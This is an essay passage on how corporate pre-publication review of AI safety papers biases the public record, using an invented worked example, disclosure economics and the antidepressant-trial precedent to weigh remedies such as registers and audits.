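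A leak can expose a refused paper or the earlier drafts of a softened one. Research that nobody started leaves at most someone's memory of a conversation with a lawyer. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent refusals and edits, so they aren't good evidence that review's other effects are small.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 30% of AI systems have a certain flaw and that a company's researchers study 2,000 systems, an unrealistically large number chosen to avoid fractions. The researchers report the flaw in 80% of the systems that have it and mistakenly report it in 10% of those that don't. The company's reviewers approve 50% of the adverse results and 95% of the favourable ones.

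| | Flaw present | Flaw absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems studied | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Adverse results | 480 | 140 | 620 |
| Favourable results | 120 | 1,260 | 1,380 |
| Adverse papers published | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| Favourable papers published | 114 | 1,197 | 1,311 |
| Results not published | 246 | 133 | 379 |

Of the 2,000 studies, 620 report the flaw, or 31%. Of the 1,621 papers that appear, 310 report it, or about 19%. A reader who mistook the papers for the full set of studies could work backwards from 19% to the proportion of flawed systems, *p*:

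0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.19, so *p* ≈ 0.13

She would think that 13% of systems had the flaw, less than half the true figure.

The individual papers are as reliable as they would have been without review. Of the 310 adverse papers, 240 (77%) are right, the same proportion as among the original 620 adverse results. The record is biased only because reviewers approve 95% of favourable results but 50% of adverse ones. If they approved half of each, 31% of the papers would still be adverse, and the reader would get the right answer from fewer papers. It therefore matters a great deal whether Google's reviewers make the same demands of favourable papers as of adverse ones.

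Now suppose the reader knows that the company studied a particular system, and no paper appears. The company has 379 unpublished results, and 246 of them concern a flawed system:

246 ÷ 379 ≈ 0.65

She should more than double her estimate of the chance of a flaw, from 0.30 to about 0.65.

Usually, though, outsiders don't know which systems a company has studied. Suppose there are 10,000 systems and the company studied one in five. Of the 8,000 it did not study, 2,400 have the flaw. The reader sees no paper on any of those 8,000, or on the 379 whose results the company kept back, and she can't tell the two groups apart:

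(2,400 + 246) ÷ (8,000 + 379) ≈ 0.32

Her estimate has hardly moved. It would reach only 0.33 if the reviewers blocked every adverse result. A company that keeps its studies secret can therefore suppress nearly all its bad news without giving readers much reason to suspect any particular product. If it published a list of the studies it had begun, even without their results, a missing paper would raise her estimate to 0.65.

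### What paper counts leave out

The company in the example could truthfully say that it had published 1,621 safety papers, 310 of them critical. A competitor that did only 1,621 studies, published them all and had the flaw in just 13% of its systems would appear to have the same record. An outsider who counted the papers, or even the critical ones, could not tell which company had withheld studies.

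Counts like Rohin Shah's rough tally of safety papers, or the hundreds of papers DeepMind says it publishes, can show that a company has not given up publishing on safety, but they do not show what it refused. Estimating that would require knowing how many papers authors submitted for review and what those papers found. No refusal rate is public, though Google may already have much of this information, because the Walkout group drew its figures on late approvals from internal data.

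### Silence as bad news

Readers might try to protect themselves by assuming the worst whenever a company says nothing. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives an economic argument for doing so. It models a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may withhold any of them but may not lie. The better the buyer thinks the product is, the more she buys and the more commission he earns.

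The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of a product than the full facts would. A rational buyer who understands his motives will also be right on average, so if her opinion is never too low, it can never be too high either. It must therefore match the full facts every time. She achieves this by assuming that anything he leaves out is unfavourable, so he gains nothing by hiding it.

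If readers assumed the worst whenever an AI company withheld a result, the company would have no reason to block an adverse paper. But Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell whether the salesman has reported everything he knows. He mentioned that the salesman might be able to hide how many facts he had, but did not explore the possibility. Readers of AI research usually can't tell what has been withheld, because they don't know how many studies a company has done.

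*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. In one, investors don't know whether a silent manager has any information, so they can't assume he is hiding bad news. Similarly, most of the systems without a paper in the worked example were never studied.

Milgrom's basic model also assumes that publishing a favourable result does the publisher no harm, but a favourable safety paper might describe a training method that Google wants to keep from OpenAI. So even a reader who knew that Google had refused a paper couldn't be sure that the result was unfavourable. In the example, 69 of the 379 unpublished results were favourable.

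People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a simple version of the game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the players on the other side were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Customers don't get that feedback if they never learn that a company refused a paper.

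Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then picks the most favourable ones. A policy specialist who reads Google's launch reports but has never heard of the longer papers behind them is in a fairly similar position. A company can mislead such a reader by what it chooses to promote, even if it publishes everything.

### The antidepressant trials

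In medicine, researchers have been able to count the unpublished studies. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application for approval. They specify in advance how they will measure the outcome and later submit the results, including the raw data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and searched the journals for matching papers.

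| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgment | Published as positive against the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, had positive results. In the FDA's data, 51% of trials were positive. The drugs did beat a placebo in the full data, but their average advantage looked 32% larger in the journals. About 97% of the positive trials appeared in journals, compared with 39% of the others, a wider gap than the one between 95% and 50% in the invented example.

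The 11 trials published as positive despite the FDA's judgment show an extreme form of softened wording. In each, the outcome the company had specified in advance was not statistically significant, and the article highlighted a more favorable one. Nine of the articles left out the planned result. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which examined these 74 trials and 31 others, found a milder form in five articles that reported a negative result but concluded in the abstract that the treatment was effective. A specialist who checks the numbers can catch this, but a busy doctor who reads only the abstract probably won't. The lawyers' edits to the paper on training data would have affected readers in a similar way.

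The comparison with AI has several limits. Most importantly, nobody outside Google has anything like the FDA's list, so the size of the gap in medicine can't be used to estimate the gap at Google. Turner and colleagues also could not tell whether companies had failed to submit their papers or journals had rejected them, whereas Google's review happens before any journal or conference is involved. Finally, a drug trial has one main question with a fairly clear answer, but an AI safety study may produce a dozen results that researchers could reasonably describe as good or bad.

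Refusals are also less harmful in AI because an outsider may well rediscover a flaw that Google has kept quiet. Almost anyone can test a public chatbot for an afternoon, while a drug trial takes far more money and time, though outside testing does not help with unreleased models. But a refused AI paper may never reach a regulator, whereas the FDA had seen the negative trials when it approved the drugs.

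### What a six-month delay costs

The research organisation Epoch AI found in 2026 that the lead in AI capability changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, it would change three or four times during a six-month embargo. If DeepMind's researchers compared Gemini with the best competing model and finished in January, readers would not see the results until July, when both models might have successors.

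Other papers would stay useful longer. A new way to train a model to resist jailbreaks may still work on the next version, and a flaw matters as long as people use the model that has it. Delay does the most harm to comparisons that customers and regulators would use to choose between current products.

The seven-week figure also helps explain why a company would want an embargo. A competitor that learns a technique six months late has missed several chances to use it to take the lead. Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors waited 90 days before publishing their attack on ChatGPT, almost long enough for the lead to change twice, but OpenAI could use that time to fix the flaw. An embargo meant to hold back competitors gives users no such benefit.

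Delaying papers can bias what the public knows even if every paper is eventually published. Suppose that a company sells each model for a year and publishes favourable results at launch and adverse ones six months later. Customers would see only the favourable results for the first half of the time each model was on sale. The reported embargo at DeepMind applied to papers on strategic subjects, and there is no evidence that it was longer for adverse findings.

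### Topics and people

The worked example can also show why researchers avoid certain topics. Suppose a researcher at that company needs publications for her career. If she studies a system that she thinks has a 70% chance of the flaw, her paper has about a 68% chance of getting through review. If she thinks the chance of the flaw is only 10%, her paper has about an 87% chance. She would do better to study systems that she thinks are unlikely to have the flaw, but those least need studying. This can happen without the company forbidding any topic, and its managers may not notice it.

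Staff departures may strengthen this effect. The people who mind the review most are likely to leave first, and their replacements will know the rules when they join. A laboratory could therefore have fewer disputes over publication each year even as its review became stricter.

### The case for review

This doesn't mean a company should publish everything its researchers write. Google pays for the work, and competitors read its papers. If it couldn't protect valuable ideas, it would have less reason to fund research. Suppose the company in the worked example gave up its control over publication and, as a result, funded only half as many studies. It would do 1,000 studies and publish 310 adverse results, the same number it published under biased review. It would also find about half as many flaws in its own systems, so it could fix fewer.

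Review for quality can make the record more accurate. In the example, 140 of the 620 adverse results are false alarms, and a reviewer who could recognise and stop them would help readers. Sometimes only colleagues inside the company can recognise such errors. Correcting the carbon estimate in the "stochastic parrots" paper, for example, required details that Google's engineers had and outsiders lacked. But a fair reviewer would look just as hard for the 120 favourable results that missed a real flaw.

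In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues make the strongest argument for withholding dangerous detail. They studied how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear research handle results that people could use to do harm. A laboratory can publish a withheld paper later, but it cannot take back one it has released. Open publication also helps the least careful developers most, because even if most laboratories are cautious, the others can read the same papers and may be the quickest to use them. They suggest that DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which showed how to get a better model from the same computing power, may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

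This argument supports secrecy about how to build more capable systems much more strongly than secrecy about their flaws. Nobody can build a stronger model from knowing that Gemini fails 12% of jailbreak tests, although the successful prompts could help someone misuse it. Wasil and colleagues accept that outside researchers need information to detect flaws. The point that withholding is reversible also gets weaker with time, since a finding about a model is of little use to people once they have stopped using it.

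The law sometimes requires reviewers to remove material from a paper, such as customers' personal data or information that a business partner supplied in confidence, regardless of what the authors or managers prefer.

Keeping a customer's name, a chip design or a working attack private is a good reason to have reviewers, and in a few cases to refuse a paper outright. More often a reviewer could remove that detail and keep the finding, and the need to protect it is a poor reason to hide the fact that a study took place.

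### Testing the remedies

People who want fairer review could ask for deadlines for reviewers, written reasons, appeals to outsiders, public registers of studies or third-party audits. Each would help with some of the five effects but do little about the others.

| Remedy | Refusal | Delay | Softened wording | Topics never begun | Researchers who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reviewers | Prevents refusal by inaction | Shortens slow reviews, but not embargoes | No effect | Little effect | Removes one frustration |
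| Written reasons | Authors can answer or revise | Little effect | Shows who asked for an edit, and why | Little effect | Removes one frustration |
| Appeal to outsiders | Can reverse it | May add to it | Can restore the authors' wording | Helps if researchers trust the panel | May persuade some to stay |
| Study register | Shows that a paper is missing | Shows how late it is | Exposes a switch from the planned measure | No effect | Keeps a record of unfinished work |
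| Third-party audit | Auditors can report the flaw themselves | Depends on when they may publish | Auditors choose their own words | Auditors can begin the study | Replaces part of the lost work |

Google's two-week rule set a deadline for authors. A rule that gave reviewers two weeks to object would let authors go ahead if nobody had objected by then. Under such a rule, Google could not have ordered Timnit Gebru to withdraw her paper six weeks after she submitted it. The company would need an exception for dangerous material. Hurried reviewers might also reject papers they hadn't had time to read, though requiring written reasons would make that harder.

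Once reasons are in writing, people can compare them, even though managers can still write down the most respectable reason and keep the real one to themselves. If reviewers refused a critical paper for omitting recent research but approved a flattering one with the same fault, the critical paper's authors would have evidence of bias instead of a suspicion.

Appeals matter most when the people who decide have a stake in the result, as with the committee that refused the chip-design rebuttal. Wasil and colleagues recommend review boards drawn from a laboratory's own safety and security teams. Such a board would be well qualified to judge danger, but its members would still work for the company whose product the paper criticised. Two or three outside scientists, bound by confidentiality, could settle disputes over quality. They would be less able to judge which secrets were commercially valuable,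 and Google would presumably choose and pay them.

Some evidence suggests that registers work. Registration requirements for medical trials began in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier comparison on 30 trials of four newer drugs. The share of negative trials that journals reported in line with the FDA's judgment had risen from 11% to 47%.

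Their list of trials suggests a closer link between registration and publication. Of the 15 negative trials, eight have an identifier from a public register, and all eight were published in journals, although two were reported in a way that conflicted with the FDA's judgment. Only one of the seven trials without an identifier was published. But five of the six unpublished trials were of a single drug, vilazodone, so its developers' habits may explain much of the difference. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, which could have made them easier to publish.

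In the worked example, a register would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw to 65%. It would also give the company a reason to release the 69 favourable results it had held back, since releasing them would clear those systems of suspicion. Every result still withheld would then be adverse, and the reader would put the chance of a flaw at 77%, just as if she had read the paper. Milgrom's argument would begin to apply, and the company would gain much less by refusing publication.

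A register would be hard to apply to all AI research. A researcher may try dozens of prompts in a morning without a fixed plan, and competitors would study the entries for hints about new products. Covering only formal safety tests of released models would be more practical. For other work, a company could adopt Wasil and colleagues' proposal to store findings in private repositories with time stamps. The public wouldn't see the findings, but an auditor could later check what the company had known and when. Drug companies register their trials because they can't sell a drug without the FDA's approval, whereas a company that left a study off a voluntary AI register would risk only embarrassment.

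Shah told 80,000 Hours that a company can usually get out of a voluntary commitment it has published, and noted that Anthropic had weakened the wording of its safety policy. He prefers independent audits. When Wiblin compared these with the work of central banks, whose experts constantly monitor commercial banks' books, Shah said that was almost exactly the model he wanted. Auditors could also begin studies that no employee had dared to propose. But there would be few auditors, they would depend on the company for access unless a law guaranteed it, and they could not repeat the work of hundreds of researchers.

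Readers could sometimes correct for the effect of review without seeing the refused papers. An auditor with access to Google's approval records could publish the share of adverse papers that passed review and the share of favourable ones. In the worked example, these are 50% and 95%. A reader could divide the 310 approved adverse papers by 0.5 and the 1,311 approved favourable ones by 0.95 to recover the original 620 and 1,380 results.
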